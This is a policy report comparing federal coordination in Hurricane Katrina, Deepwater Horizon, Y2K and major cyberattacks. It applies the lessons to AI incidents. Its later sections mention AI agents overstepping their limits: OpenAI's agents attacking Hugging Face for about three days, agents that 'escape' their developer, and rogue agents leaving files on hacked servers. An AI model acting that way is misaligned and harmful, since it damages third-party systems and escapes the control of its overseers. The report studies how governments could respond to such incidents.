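Federal law settles in advance who leads the response to hurricanes and oil spills, whereas President Obama had to improvise a coordinator for Ebola and the lead on COVID-19 changed hands twice in 50 days. But shortly before Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in 2005, the Department of Homeland Security created a second post alongside the one set by law, and responders could not tell which official was in charge. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the government again put a senior official above the leader designated by law. The legal position was much clearer this time, but there was plenty of other conflict.

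### The incident command system

Both responses used the incident command system, a standard way of organizing people from many agencies in an emergency. California's fire agencies developed it after wildfires in 1970 killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. Moynihan (2007) writes in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that their crews had no common vocabulary or communication system and often worked at cross-purposes.

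If one agency is clearly responsible, a single incident commander leads. Four sections work under the commander: operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The planning section writes an action plan with goals and tasks for the next period, typically 24 hours. Everyone uses the same names for jobs and equipment, so people from another agency can step into a position quickly.

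Each leader supervises only a few people, usually three to seven. As the response grows, it adds layers so that no leader supervises more people directly. With five people under each leader, a commander with three layers below directs 155 people (5 + 25 + 125). A fourth layer raises the total to 780.

When several agencies or governments are responsible, their senior representatives form a unified command. They agree on one set of objectives and one plan, but each agency or government keeps authority over its own people. The government also uses this idea for major cyberattacks. Carwile's *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* points out that the term can mislead soldiers, because a "unified command" in the US military has a single commander.

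In 2004 Homeland Security told all federal responders to adopt the system, along with any state or local responders who received federal emergency money.

### Katrina's two federal leaders

Under the Stafford Act, the president must appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer immediately after declaring an emergency or major disaster. This officer had always led the federal response on the ground. In December 2004, Homeland Security's new National Response Plan added a Principal Federal Official to represent the homeland security secretary.

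| | Federal Coordinating Officer | Principal Federal Official |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Stafford Act | National Response Plan, which is not a statute |
| Who appoints | The president | The homeland security secretary |
| Area | Normally one state | Can be several states |
| Can commit federal disaster money? | Yes | No |
| Can direct other federal agencies? | Yes, with power delegated by the president | No |
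| In Louisiana during Katrina | William Lokey of FEMA | Michael Brown, then Thad Allen |

The reason for the new post of principal official was that nobody below Washington could coordinate a disaster that crossed state lines. But the plan called this person the "lead federal official" while denying them "directive authority" over the coordinating officer. A large exercise in April 2005 had already shown that responders confused the two posts. The head of Alabama's emergency agency later told the Senate that in Louisiana "we had two people in charge", according to *Failures in National Response Plan* (2006), a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's report.

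| Date in 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 26 | Forecasts point to New Orleans, about 56 hours before landfall |
| August 27 | President Bush declares an emergency in Louisiana |
| August 29 | Katrina makes landfall soon after 6 a.m., and levees fail |
| August 30 | Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff appoints Brown, FEMA's director, as principal official and convenes a planning group of senior officials |
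| September 1 | Buses to evacuate New Orleans arrive in large numbers |
| September 9 | Allen, a Coast Guard vice admiral, replaces Brown |
| September 14 | State and federal officials in Louisiana complete their first joint action plan |
| Late September | Allen also becomes coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama |

*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House select committee, concluded that Chertoff should have appointed a principal official on August 27, two days before landfall. Chertoff waited until about 36 hours after landfall, then chose Brown, who had not taken the required training. He told the committee that Brown was his "battlefield commander", but by law the coordinating officer was in command, not the principal official. A Sun Journal (2005) story published two weeks after the storm made the same mistake, treating the new title as the source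 of Brown's power to mobilize agencies.

Allen set up a separate command and made operational decisions without going through Lokey's office, according to Moynihan. Homeland Security then realized that Allen could neither spend federal money nor direct other agencies. It solved this by also giving him the coordinating officers' posts, although the National Response Plan was not designed for one person to hold both roles.

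The merger did some damage in Mississippi. Bill Carwile, the coordinating officer there, had built a close working relationship with state officials. He thought the job required working beside them in the state, and that Allen had paid no attention to Mississippi until then. Carwile became a deputy and soon left.

### How much delay did the confusion cause?

An earlier appointment alone might not have brought the buses sooner, because the principal official could not order any. The House committee's complaint about the planning group is more convincing. The group had members from all the main agencies and might have started planning an evacuation during the weekend before landfall. White House staff had pressed for it to meet then. Instead, FEMA's field teams began planning on Tuesday evening, and most of the buses came on Thursday. The committee conceded that nobody can know what the group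 would have done with the extra time.

The White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), put more blame on the plans. Federal agencies normally wait for a state to ask for help, which responders call a "pull" system. But local officials who have lost their phones, vehicles and offices can't make a proper request. An annex to the National Response Plan allowed agencies to "push" supplies toward a catastrophe without being asked, though the supplies would generally wait at staging areas until the state requested them. Chertoff never activated the annex. Department officials argued that it was meant for disasters that come without warning, though a draft supplement to it mentioned hurricanes.

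That supplement listed, hour by hour, what each agency should send. It was 99 percent complete by late 2004, and every agency had approved it except the Pentagon, which objected to the terms for reimbursing medical care. The agencies did not settle the dispute until about September 6, 2005, eight days after landfall, and apparently only after the White House intervened. This harmful delay came from the requirement that every agency agree, and it had nothing to do with the two federal leaders.

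Putting two agencies in charge of the same work also caused delay. The National Response Plan made Homeland Security and the Justice Department jointly responsible for public safety without dividing the work between them. The Senate committee found that this contributed to a late federal law enforcement response. The joint lead on AI testing under Executive Order 14409 carries a similar risk.

Mississippi's response went much better than Louisiana's under the same federal plan. FEMA's William Carwile and the state's emergency director, Robert Latham, had a working unified command after two or three days of chaos. In Louisiana, state and federal officials took 13 days to agree on joint priorities and 16 to produce a joint plan. Mississippi's responders had trained in incident command. Carwile had worked closely with Latham since before the storm and had placed FEMA staff in three county emergency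 centers. Louisiana's emergency office had fewer than 50 people, and two days after landfall it was paying a consultant to explain incident command to them.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Louisiana had a flooded city and Brown and Allen spent most of their time there. But the state's problems began before Chertoff appointed anyone, so having two federal leaders probably contributed less to the delay than the lack of preparation and the size of the flood.

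### What Congress changed in 2006

In the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed on October 4, 2006, Congress wrote the limits on the principal official's role into law rather than giving the post legal power. The principal official may not replace the command structure at the scene or direct the coordinating officer. The act also lets the president appoint one coordinating officer for a disaster that covers several states, which met the need that had justified creating the principal official's post. From December 2007, Congress's annual spending laws barred Homeland Security from paying for a principal official in Stafford Act disasters.

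Other provisions of the act strengthened FEMA. They required its head to have experience in emergency management and made that person the president's principal adviser on the subject, with the right to make recommendations directly to Congress. They also restricted the homeland security secretary's power to move FEMA's functions elsewhere in the department. The act confirmed that the federal government may send urgent help before a state requests it. Waiting for requests was a cause of delay that a clearer chain of command would not have removed.

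### Deepwater Horizon: the Coast Guard already had the lead

On April 20, 2010, an explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP off Louisiana. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until July 15.

After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, Congress decided who would lead the response to a major oil spill. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the president to direct all federal, state and private efforts to clean up a spill that seriously threatens public health or welfare. Under a federal regulation called the National Contingency Plan, a Federal On-Scene Coordinator exercises that power. In coastal waters the coordinator is a Coast Guard officer, designated before any spill happens. The company responsible does most of the work and pays for it, but the coordinator can give it orders. The coordinator can also draw on a trust fund, so work can start before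 the bill is settled.

The Coast Guard was therefore in charge from the first night. On April 29, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano declared the first "spill of national significance". On May 1, the administration named Allen, by then the head of the Coast Guard, as National Incident Commander.

Under the regulation, the national commander takes over the on-scene coordinator's dealings with the public and affected groups and coordinates resources at the national level, while the on-scene coordinator still runs the cleanup. Allen spent much of his time with governors, cabinet members, BP's executives and the press, which left the officers in the Gulf freer to manage thousands of boats and workers. The response was already under way when he was appointed, as the Ebola response was when Klain was appointed, so his post can't explain how quickly it began.

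### Conflict with Louisiana, the EPA and BP

The law put the federal government in charge of the oil spill response, but not everyone accepted this. Gulf Coast officials had years of experience with hurricanes, for which the Stafford Act has states lead and the federal government support them. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the presidential commission on the spill, found that Louisiana did not empower its representatives in the unified command. Most decisions had to go through the governor's office, and the state's representative could not even approve the daily plan.

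Parish officials also competed for boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil off the shore, and the Coast Guard sometimes placed it to satisfy them instead of putting it where it would do the most good. Governor Bobby Jindal wanted to build long sand berms offshore to catch the oil. Federal experts doubted that they would work. Allen had full legal authority over the response and Jindal had none, but Allen approved the berms under heavy political pressure and made BP pay for them. By the commission's account, they cost about $220 million and caught at most about 1,000 barrels of oil.

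The on-scene coordinator also lacked full control over chemicals that break up oil, because the regulation requires the EPA to agree to any use that officials have not approved in advance. Nobody had planned to spray the chemicals at a wellhead a mile below the surface, so BP had to test the method before the EPA allowed it in mid-May. This delay seems easier to defend than the Pentagon's in 2004 and 2005, because the environmental risk was new and the EPA was the agency best placed to judge it.

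The government depended on BP to close the well, because no agency had the equipment or much of the expertise. In May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar threatened to push BP out of the way, but Allen publicly asked what the government would replace BP with. Energy Secretary Steven Chu brought in scientists from the national laboratories, who at first mainly advised. By July, BP needed the government's permission for major steps, and Allen extended the final test of the new cap a day at a time while the scientists studied the pressure readings. The government could properly use its authority over BP only once it had people who could judge what BP told it.

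The government was most embarrassed by its estimates of the flow. On April 28 the Coast Guard raised its figure from 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day, based on a government scientist's rough calculation. The new figure stood for four weeks, although outside researchers who studied BP's underwater video in mid-May estimated much higher flows. Allen set up a technical group on May 19, and the government eventually concluded that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 4.9 million barrels in total. BP disputed the total, and a federal court later adopted a lower one.

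BP had a financial interest in a low estimate because federal fines depend on the number of barrels spilled. At $1,100 a barrel, the basic maximum, the gap between 5,000 barrels a day and the government's final total came to about $4.9 billion in potential fines. The commission thought that the low figures might have hampered planning to stop the leak, and that they made the government look either incompetent or less than candid. Allen's post helped because it let him assemble scientists from several agencies and universities, but he did so 29 days after the explosion.

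### When incident command works

Moynihan compared Katrina with two California wildfires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the 2001 attack on the Pentagon. He returned to the subject in a journal article, *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009). The case studies suggest that the system works best when responders have rehearsed their tasks, know each other and accept the commander's authority.

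Oklahoma City's responders had done a disaster exercise together the year before the bombing. One of them called it "a godsend" because people knew their roles when they could not reach their supervisors. At the Pentagon, the Arlington County Fire Department was in command. It had used the command system on routine calls for years because it believed that a department that didn't practice it daily would never be able to use it in a major disaster.

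In both attacks, federal agencies could have claimed control, since the targets were federal buildings. FEMA initially wanted to take over in Oklahoma City, but Attorney General Janet Reno told it to assist the local fire chief. The FBI ran the crime scene and let rescue come first. Its senior agent there had seen relations with local police break down during the 1993 siege at Waco and wanted to avoid a repeat. At the Pentagon, an assistant county fire chief, James Schwartz, commanded alone for the first hours and then brought the other main agencies into a unified command. He thought FEMA would have taken over if his department had been slower to establish itself.

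California's 2003 wildfires show that even well-practiced responders can lose coordination. The state's firefighters knew the system better than anyone, but their plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours, and some crews acted on their own because no working command could reach them.

It is hard to know how much practice and trust contributed to the success in Oklahoma City and at the Pentagon, because each attack hit one accessible site and injured hundreds of people. Katrina affected about 92,000 square miles, and one researcher counted more than 500 organizations in the response. Moynihan accepts that no network of responders could have prevented a disaster on that scale. He also warns that little strong evidence supports using incident command in every kind of emergency. The comparison between Mississippi and Louisiana supports his view of training and trust, since both states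 faced the same storm.

The Deepwater Horizon response fits the same pattern. The Coast Guard had practiced for a major spill as recently as March 2010, and its own part of the command kept working. The problems came from Louisiana officials who were used to leading and from a deep-sea blowout that neither BP nor the government had prepared for.

### A coordinator with authority and one without

Allen was added as a coordinator in both disasters. In 2005 he was placed above coordinating officers who held the legal authority, worked for a different agency and did not have to obey him. In 2010 the on-scene coordinator also held the legal authority, but was a Coast Guard officer like Allen, and a single regulation described both jobs. Adding a coordinator caused little confusion when the person with legal authority was in the same chain of command.

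Giving the coordinator the authority, as Homeland Security did in late September 2005, ends arguments over who can sign. But one person then has more to oversee, and in Mississippi the change disrupted a command that was working. This approach makes most sense when the main problem is a conflict between agencies, or when a disaster extends beyond any existing official's authority.

Jay Clayton's position as leader of the AI task force is closer to Allen's in early September 2005. He can call the agencies together, but the Commerce Department has the power to control exports. President Trump can order the commerce secretary to cooperate, which would give Clayton much of what Allen got from his second appointment. But Trump cannot give Clayton a power that Congress never granted. The Coast Guard could give BP orders from the first night because Congress had passed the necessary law 20 years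 earlier.

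## How well did coordination work for the year 2000 problem and for major cyberattacks?

The Coast Guard could give BP orders, but the officials who handled the year 2000 computer problem and the major cyberattacks of 2020 and 2021 mostly had to persuade companies. These cases are the closest precedents for AI because private firms owned most of the systems at risk and few people had the skills to repair them.

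### The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, which could have disrupted anything from benefit payments to maintenance schedules. In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, suggested that President Clinton appoint a "czar" for the problem. On February 4, 1998, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order. Its chair, John Koskinen, had been deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, until July 1997, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998).

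The council brought together senior officials from more than 30 agencies, but Koskinen had only a handful of staff. More than 25 working groups each covered one sector, such as electricity, oil and gas, or finance. An agency that already dealt with an industry usually led that industry's group. The Energy Department, for example, asked the electricity industry's reliability body to survey the utilities. The council therefore didn't need its own experts on every industry, and companies could talk to people they knew.

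Koskinen could not make companies repair their systems, though some regulators could do so in their own industries. Federal bank examiners checked every bank they supervised, and finance was among the best-prepared industries. Elsewhere the council depended on voluntary reports from companies, and many said little because they could be sued over inaccurate statements about their readiness. On July 14, 1998, Clinton proposed a law to protect such statements, and he signed it 97 days later. Congress probably acted so fast because the law protected companies and imposed no duties on them.

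The Y2K council ran an information center around the clock from December 30, 1999, to January 3, 2000. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported that the center stayed open to watch for problems on February 29, then closed that spring.

### Did the council speed up federal repairs?

OMB began publishing quarterly figures on federal systems nine months before the council was created. In the first report, agencies listed 7,649 critical systems, and no agency admitted to being behind schedule (Ferris, 1997, *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule*).

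| Date | Critical federal systems ready | Average gain per month since the previous date (percentage points) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | | OMB's first report |
| November 1997 | 27% | 1.0 | OMB moves the final deadline from November to March 1999 |
| February 1998 | 35% | 2.7 | Clinton creates the council |
| May 1998 | 40% | 1.7 | |
| August 1998 | 50% | 3.3 | |
| November 1998 | 61% | 3.7 | |
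| February 1999 | 79% | 6.0 | |
| March 31, 1999 | 92% | 9.0 | OMB's deadline |
| May 1999 | 93% | 0.7 | |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | 1.0 | |

Progress slowed slightly in the council's first three months, then sped up until OMB's deadline and almost stopped after it. This pattern suggests that the deadline, which OMB had set before the council existed, mattered more than the council. But a system counted as ready only after testing, so the gains in early 1999 partly reflect repairs that agencies had begun in 1998, when Koskinen was already pressing them.

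OMB could also put more pressure on agencies than the council could. It told the agencies furthest behind in 1997 to expect no money for new computer projects unrelated to the year 2000. It also sorted the 24 largest agencies into three tiers and published the results. OMB's *6th Quarterly Report* listed seven agencies in the bottom tier as of August 1998, including the State Department, which OMB had just downgraded. Congress added to the pressure that autumn, when Representative Steve Horn, a California Republican, gave the government a D for its preparations. Lawmakers also approved more than $3 billion in emergency funds.

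The effects of the council and OMB are hard to separate because the two worked together. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) shows that Koskinen was to attend the monthly briefings for senior officials at six lagging agencies. Koskinen could speak for the president at those meetings, while OMB controlled the budget requests. The council's contribution was probably larger outside the government, where control of budgets gave OMB no influence.

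The percentages also overstate the agencies' progress, because their lists of critical systems shrank. The White House reported 8,589 such systems in late 1997. By June 1999 the total was 6,190, according to Nextgov's *OMB confident most fed systems ready for 2000* (1999). Ninety-three percent of the shorter list is about 5,760 systems, or 67 percent of the longer one. Agencies had good reason to drop some systems, since retiring an obsolete program was often cheaper than repairing it. But an agency could also improve its score by reclassifying a late system as not critical. Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) reported that the list lost 647 systems in one quarter of 1998.

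GAO (1999) told Congress that, even on the shorter list, 11 agencies had missed the March 1999 deadline for some of their systems. They still had nine months to finish because OMB had set its deadline well before January 1, 2000, which could not be moved.

### Was the danger overstated?

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon lost data from reconnaissance satellites for several hours, but power, telephones and banks kept working. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". In a January interview published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen likewise said the quiet New Year proved that the repairs had succeeded.

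Skeptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders of the American effort replied that many of the less prepared countries relied less on computers, and that late starters could use fixes software makers had already written for others. The first reply does not explain Italy, a rich industrial country. The second is more convincing for commercial software than for programs an agency or bank had written itself.

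Both sides were probably partly right. Programmers found and fixed many date errors in accounting and benefits software, but fears that hidden chips would shut down power plants and factories were exaggerated. No one knows how many failures would have happened without the council, so it is unclear how many it prevented.

### How AI differs from the year 2000 problem

Everyone knew the date of the year 2000 problem and agreed on what a repaired system should do. A company that neglected its repairs would mostly have harmed itself and its customers, whereas an AI developer that neglects safety can harm people who have never dealt with it. The developer may also fall behind competitors if it slows down to be careful. Both differences make it harder to coordinate AI developers through persuasion.

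The move to new encryption after Anthropic and OpenAI's disclosure of December 2026 is a closer match to the year 2000 problem. Replacement standards exist, thousands of organizations must each convert their own systems, and sector working groups and published progress figures would suit the task. The main difference is that nobody knows when an attacker will find the same weaknesses, so OMB could set a deadline for agencies but could not know whether it was early enough.

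### Who does what under PPD-41

The government can't know when a cyberattack will come, so it assigned the roles in advance. President Obama issued PPD-41, his directive on major cyberattacks, on July 26, 2016. Lisa Monaco, his homeland security adviser, said it would answer a question companies often asked after an attack, "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*.

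The first federal agency to learn of an attack must quickly tell the others. Four kinds of work then run at the same time.

| Work | Who leads | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force | Collecting evidence, identifying the attacker, finding other victims, disrupting the attack |
| Asset response | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Helping victims secure their systems, warning others at risk |
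| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyzing the threat, finding gaps in what agencies know |
| Managing the effects on the victim | The victim | Keeping the business or agency running, dealing with customers, the press and legal duties |

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) reserves further steps for a "significant" incident, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A White House committee called the Cyber Response Group coordinates policy, and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings together the lead agencies to manage the response. This second group forms in any of three situations:

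- The Cyber Response Group, or one of the National Security Council's two senior committees, calls for it.
- At least two of the agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group ask for it.
- The incident affects critical infrastructure that Homeland Security has identified as so important that an attack could cause a regional or national catastrophe.

The coordination group resembles the unified command used in disasters, because each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agencies agree otherwise. PPD-41 names a lead for each kind of work but nobody to lead the whole response. The chair of the Cyber Response Group coordinates policy from the White House but cannot command the agencies.

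### SolarWinds: 59 days before a named leader

Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received a compromised update, though SolarWinds estimated that the hackers broke into fewer than 100. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the campaign in December 2020 after it had gone unnoticed for months.

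The formal response began quickly. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect affected versions of Orion on December 13, and the agencies announced a coordination group three days later. But on February 9, 2021, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained to the agencies about a "disjointed and disorganized response" (Warner and Rubio 2021). They warned that tasks outside each agency's central role would "fall through the cracks", and urged the agencies to appoint a leader and to use the clause in PPD-41 that lets them transfer control of people and equipment by agreement.

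The next day the White House confirmed that Anne Neuberger would lead the response, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *SSCI Chair & Vice Chair Statement on Anne Neuberger* (2021). Neuberger had moved from NSA to the National Security Council staff the month before. The confirmation came 59 days after CISA's order, although the White House may have chosen her before the senators wrote.

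There is little evidence of a delay that ended with this announcement. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) lists 25 steps that the agencies took between December 2020 and May 2021, such as technical directives and tools for finding intruders. They took 14 before Neuberger's appointment became public and 11 after. Twelve of the 25 came in the first four weeks. The list has a gap from January 8 to February 8, which included a change of president and may partly explain the senators' impatience. A count of published steps can't show whether anyone was thinking about the response as a whole, which was the senators' main concern.

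The agencies told GAO about more specific obstacles. Officials held information at different levels of secrecy and had to pass much of it on by hand. Rules on law enforcement material also made it hard for CISA to share what the FBI had found. Of 12 agencies that reviewed their own performance, eight said that missing network records had kept them from responding quickly. Some had kept records for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none, although the intruders had been inside for months. A leader might have pushed for faster sharing but could not have recovered the missing records.

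Officials at three of the four main agencies said the coordination group had improved their work, mainly through regular meetings. They were describing a group they belonged to, but they also complained about secrecy and missing records, which makes their praise more believable.

### Microsoft Exchange: companies join the group

In early March 2021, while the agencies were still dealing with SolarWinds, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. About 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The US government later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

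CISA issued its order on March 3, but the coordination group did not meet until March 16. The delay seems to have done little harm to federal agencies. All 23 civilian agencies in GAO's review patched or disconnected their affected servers, and none reported a major incident. CISA could act without the group because the law lets it give civilian agencies such orders.

In the Exchange response, about ten private companies joined the group as formal partners. Officials told GAO that companies helped them see how many servers remained unpatched. This cooperation seems to have lasted. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response* reports that agencies and companies worked together in much the same way later that year on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software.

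Private owners of infected servers had no duty to obey CISA. In April the Justice Department obtained a court warrant that let the FBI remove the attackers' tools from privately owned servers in the United States. The authority to do this came from the court, and better coordination among the agencies could not have provided it.

The coordination groups for the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks had both dissolved by April 19, 2021. The National Security Council reviewed the SolarWinds response but planned no formal review of the Exchange response. In May, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, which was to examine SolarWinds first. The board was not set up until February 2022, and its first review covered Log4j instead.

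### Colonial Pipeline: the company decides

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers and demanded a ransom. As a precaution, the company shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast.

Colonial called the FBI, and the FBI told CISA, as PPD-41 requires. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators four days later that the company had not contacted CISA and that he did not think it would have done so on its own. Because roles within the government were clear, the company needed to make only one call. But CISA was still waiting for technical details that it needed to warn other companies, and it had no power to demand them.

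The White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response because the main danger to the public was a fuel shortage. Other departments relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours and rules on fuel blends and shipping. Energy is not one of the three lead agencies under PPD-41, but its role was compatible with the directive, which gives the agency responsible for a sector the job of understanding an attack's effects on business.

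Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and decided for itself when to restart the pipeline, which began moving fuel again on May 12. The government eased the fuel shortage, but there is little evidence that it shortened the shutdown.

Three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration required major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. The agency already had the statutory authority to require this, but had relied on voluntary guidelines.

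### Is PPD-41 still in force?

PPD-41 still appears to be in force as of December 2026. The White House planned to re-examine it along with other basic cyber policies, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025), but has not announced a replacement. The administration published its cyber strategy in March 2026 without the action plan that the national cyber director had promised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*.

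The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which explains how to carry out the directive, also dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments in early 2025, but no final version has appeared. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes new guidance for CISA's own staff on major risks and the agency's ability to respond. CISA can't use internal guidance to assign work to the FBI or the intelligence agencies.

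PPD-41 does not mention AI, and the 2016 plan has no procedure for incidents caused by AI systems. The CISA draft keeps the same four kinds of work. In January 2025, CISA published a separate guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, but it is voluntary.

### What would carry over to an AI incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident by the harm to computers, networks or data and does not require a human attacker. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face therefore fits the definition, though it may not have been serious enough to count as a significant incident. The FBI could look for the source, CISA could help the victim, and either could warn other companies. The Exchange response is also a model for including AI developers, who would know more about their agents than any official.

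However, PPD-41 is a poor fit for AI developers. It treats the attacker as someone to pursue and the victim as someone to help, but a developer whose agents escape might be both the source of the attack and a victim of it, and might also hold the best evidence. Under the directive, federal responders generally let affected companies decide when to tell other companies and the public. That is reasonable when outsiders have attacked a company, but much less so when the company's own model did the damage.

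None of the four kinds of work includes containing a model or deciding when it is safe to use again. OMB advises civilian agencies on whether to restart their networks after a major attack, but no office has a similar role for a private company's model. A court might let the FBI remove a rogue AI agent's files from hacked servers, as one did with the Exchange attackers' tools, but prosecutors would have to show probable cause of a crime. That could be difficult if nobody intended the break-in.

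The intelligence agencies would also have less to contribute if the cause was an accident in an American laboratory. The government's AI testers, in the Commerce Department and the Energy Department's laboratories, might contribute much more, but PPD-41 gives them no lead role. A coordination group can invite them, and that would be enough if its members thought to do so early. The directive would hardly apply if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, because such help might not endanger any computer.

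Speed could be the biggest problem. The SolarWinds group formed three days after CISA's first order, and the Exchange group met after 13 days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days. A group that forms after an attack can coordinate the investigation and the warnings, but the developer or the victim would usually have to stop the agents.

Investigators of an AI incident would need good records as much as the SolarWinds investigators did. In August 2021, OMB told federal agencies to keep much fuller logs of activity on their networks. The instruction does not cover AI developers, and the government could impose a similar duty on them only through contracts or a new law.

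## What does research across many cases say about central coordination and speed?

A single crisis can show what a coordinator did, but not how the response would have gone without one. Presidents tend to appoint coordinators when a response is going badly, so some improvement is likely whatever the coordinator does. Suppose each week is good or bad at random, with equal odds, and the president appoints a coordinator after three bad weeks in a row. Even if the coordinator does nothing, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of the next three weeks will be good. Coordinators can also look worse than they are if presidents save them for the hardest crises, which will probably go worse on average than the ones agencies handle alone.

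The choice of cases adds to the problem. Congress and the White House order long inquiries into failures such as Katrina, but rarely into crises that agencies handle well. Studying only successes doesn't solve this. In 2014 GAO examined four interagency groups, on subjects such as homelessness and the return of former prisoners to society. According to Government Executive (2014), GAO was looking for collaborations that had worked and the practices behind their success. Groups that failed may have used the same practices, but GAO could not find that out by reviewing only four successes.

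Comparisons of two cases are fragile too. *Future Strategic Priorities of the Swiss Decentralized Healthcare System* concludes from Britain and Switzerland that a central authority acts faster in a pandemic. It counts Britain as acting on March 3, 2020, when the government published its COVID-19 plan, and Switzerland as acting on March 13, when, according to the paper, the federal government took emergency powers. But if Britain is instead counted as acting on March 23, when it ordered people to stay at home, Switzerland acted first. Kleider and Toubeau (2026), in *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, point out that such studies have a general weakness because too many explanations fit a handful of cases.

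Few researchers measure speed. Many instead ask officials whether they worked well together, or check whether agencies consulted each other as the law required. Boin and Bynander (2015) wrote that the usual proposals for better crisis coordination "rarely solve the problem", and that researchers had no shared body of knowledge for judging them. In *Managing Crises Collaboratively*, Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues (2018) found that crisis research had not yet taken up insights from the large literature on collaboration between public bodies.

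### Networks with one agency at the center

The best-known comparison of coordinated services is *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995), a study of the organizations that served people with severe mental illness in four American cities. Provan and Milward mapped the links between the organizations using surveys, interviews, documents and observation. They then asked samples of clients, families and case managers how the clients were doing.

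The network in Providence, Rhode Island, had the best results. One mental health center coordinated most of the services there, and the state controlled its funding directly. Provan and Milward attributed success to four factors: central integration, direct control by the funder, stability and ample resources. Providence had several of these at once, and a study of only four cities cannot separate their effects. The study also measured clients' well-being, not how quickly they got help. The center in Providence treated patients itself, so it resembled a lead agency more than a White House coordinator.

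Later research has added less than one might expect. In *Do networks really work?* (2001), Provan and Milward wrote that evaluation of such networks "has generally been neglected". Jörg Raab of Tilburg University repeated their 1995 study with additional data. The USC Bedrosian Center's announcement of his talk on the results, *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, still described researchers as having "only a marginal understanding" of these networks. A 2015 study of 39 Dutch crime prevention networks by Raab and two colleagues found that the effective ones were generally centralized and at least three years old. If that holds more widely, a coordinating body created in response to a crisis will often be least effective during that crisis.

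### Czars and national security cases

Researchers do not agree on who counts as a czar. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* notes that political scientists generally use the word for White House policy coordination, or for an appointee's intense focus on one very large issue. Sollenberger and Rozell limit it to officials who make binding decisions without Senate confirmation. Their definition excludes the head of the drug policy office, whom the Senate confirms, but Vaughn and Villalobos give the "drug czar" a chapter. Vaughn's *The Contemporary Presidency Reconsidering Presidential Policy Czars* treats the definition as its own research problem.

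Sollenberger and Rozell, in *The President's Czars*, conclude that czars have generally not made the executive branch more effective or efficient. Their main objection is constitutional and would apply even if czars worked quickly, because Congress has little control over officials it did not confirm. Vaughn and Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House*, are more sympathetic. They follow czars for energy, drugs, AIDS and terrorism, and argue that presidents appoint czars to get around partisan deadlock and manage many overlapping agencies. This explains why presidents want czars but doesn't show whether czars speed up the government's work.

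Neither book measures how long decisions took. Sollenberger and Rozell's charts of czars under many presidents may provide part of the data for a better test. *All the President's Czars*, a Law & Liberty review of their book, suggested using the charts to study when presidents act alone. A researcher could also compare how long similar decisions took before and after each czar's appointment, but nobody seems to have done so.

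The Project on National Security Reform (2008), which campaigned for changes to the interagency process, published a series of case studies of how agencies had worked together since the start of the Cold War. Weitz summed up the second volume, which appeared in 2012, in *Project on National Security Reform Vol 2 Case Studies Working Group Report*. The new cases confirmed the project's earlier conclusion that performance was inconsistent. Some responses had a clear strategy and unified execution, while others had contradictory strategies or none, and money and equipment sometimes arrived late. The same flaws appeared under many presidents and in fields as different as biodefense and public diplomacy, which is evidence against blaming the way any one president organized the White House. But the project had a reason to look for flaws because it wanted reform, and its cases were narratives with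 no common measure of time.

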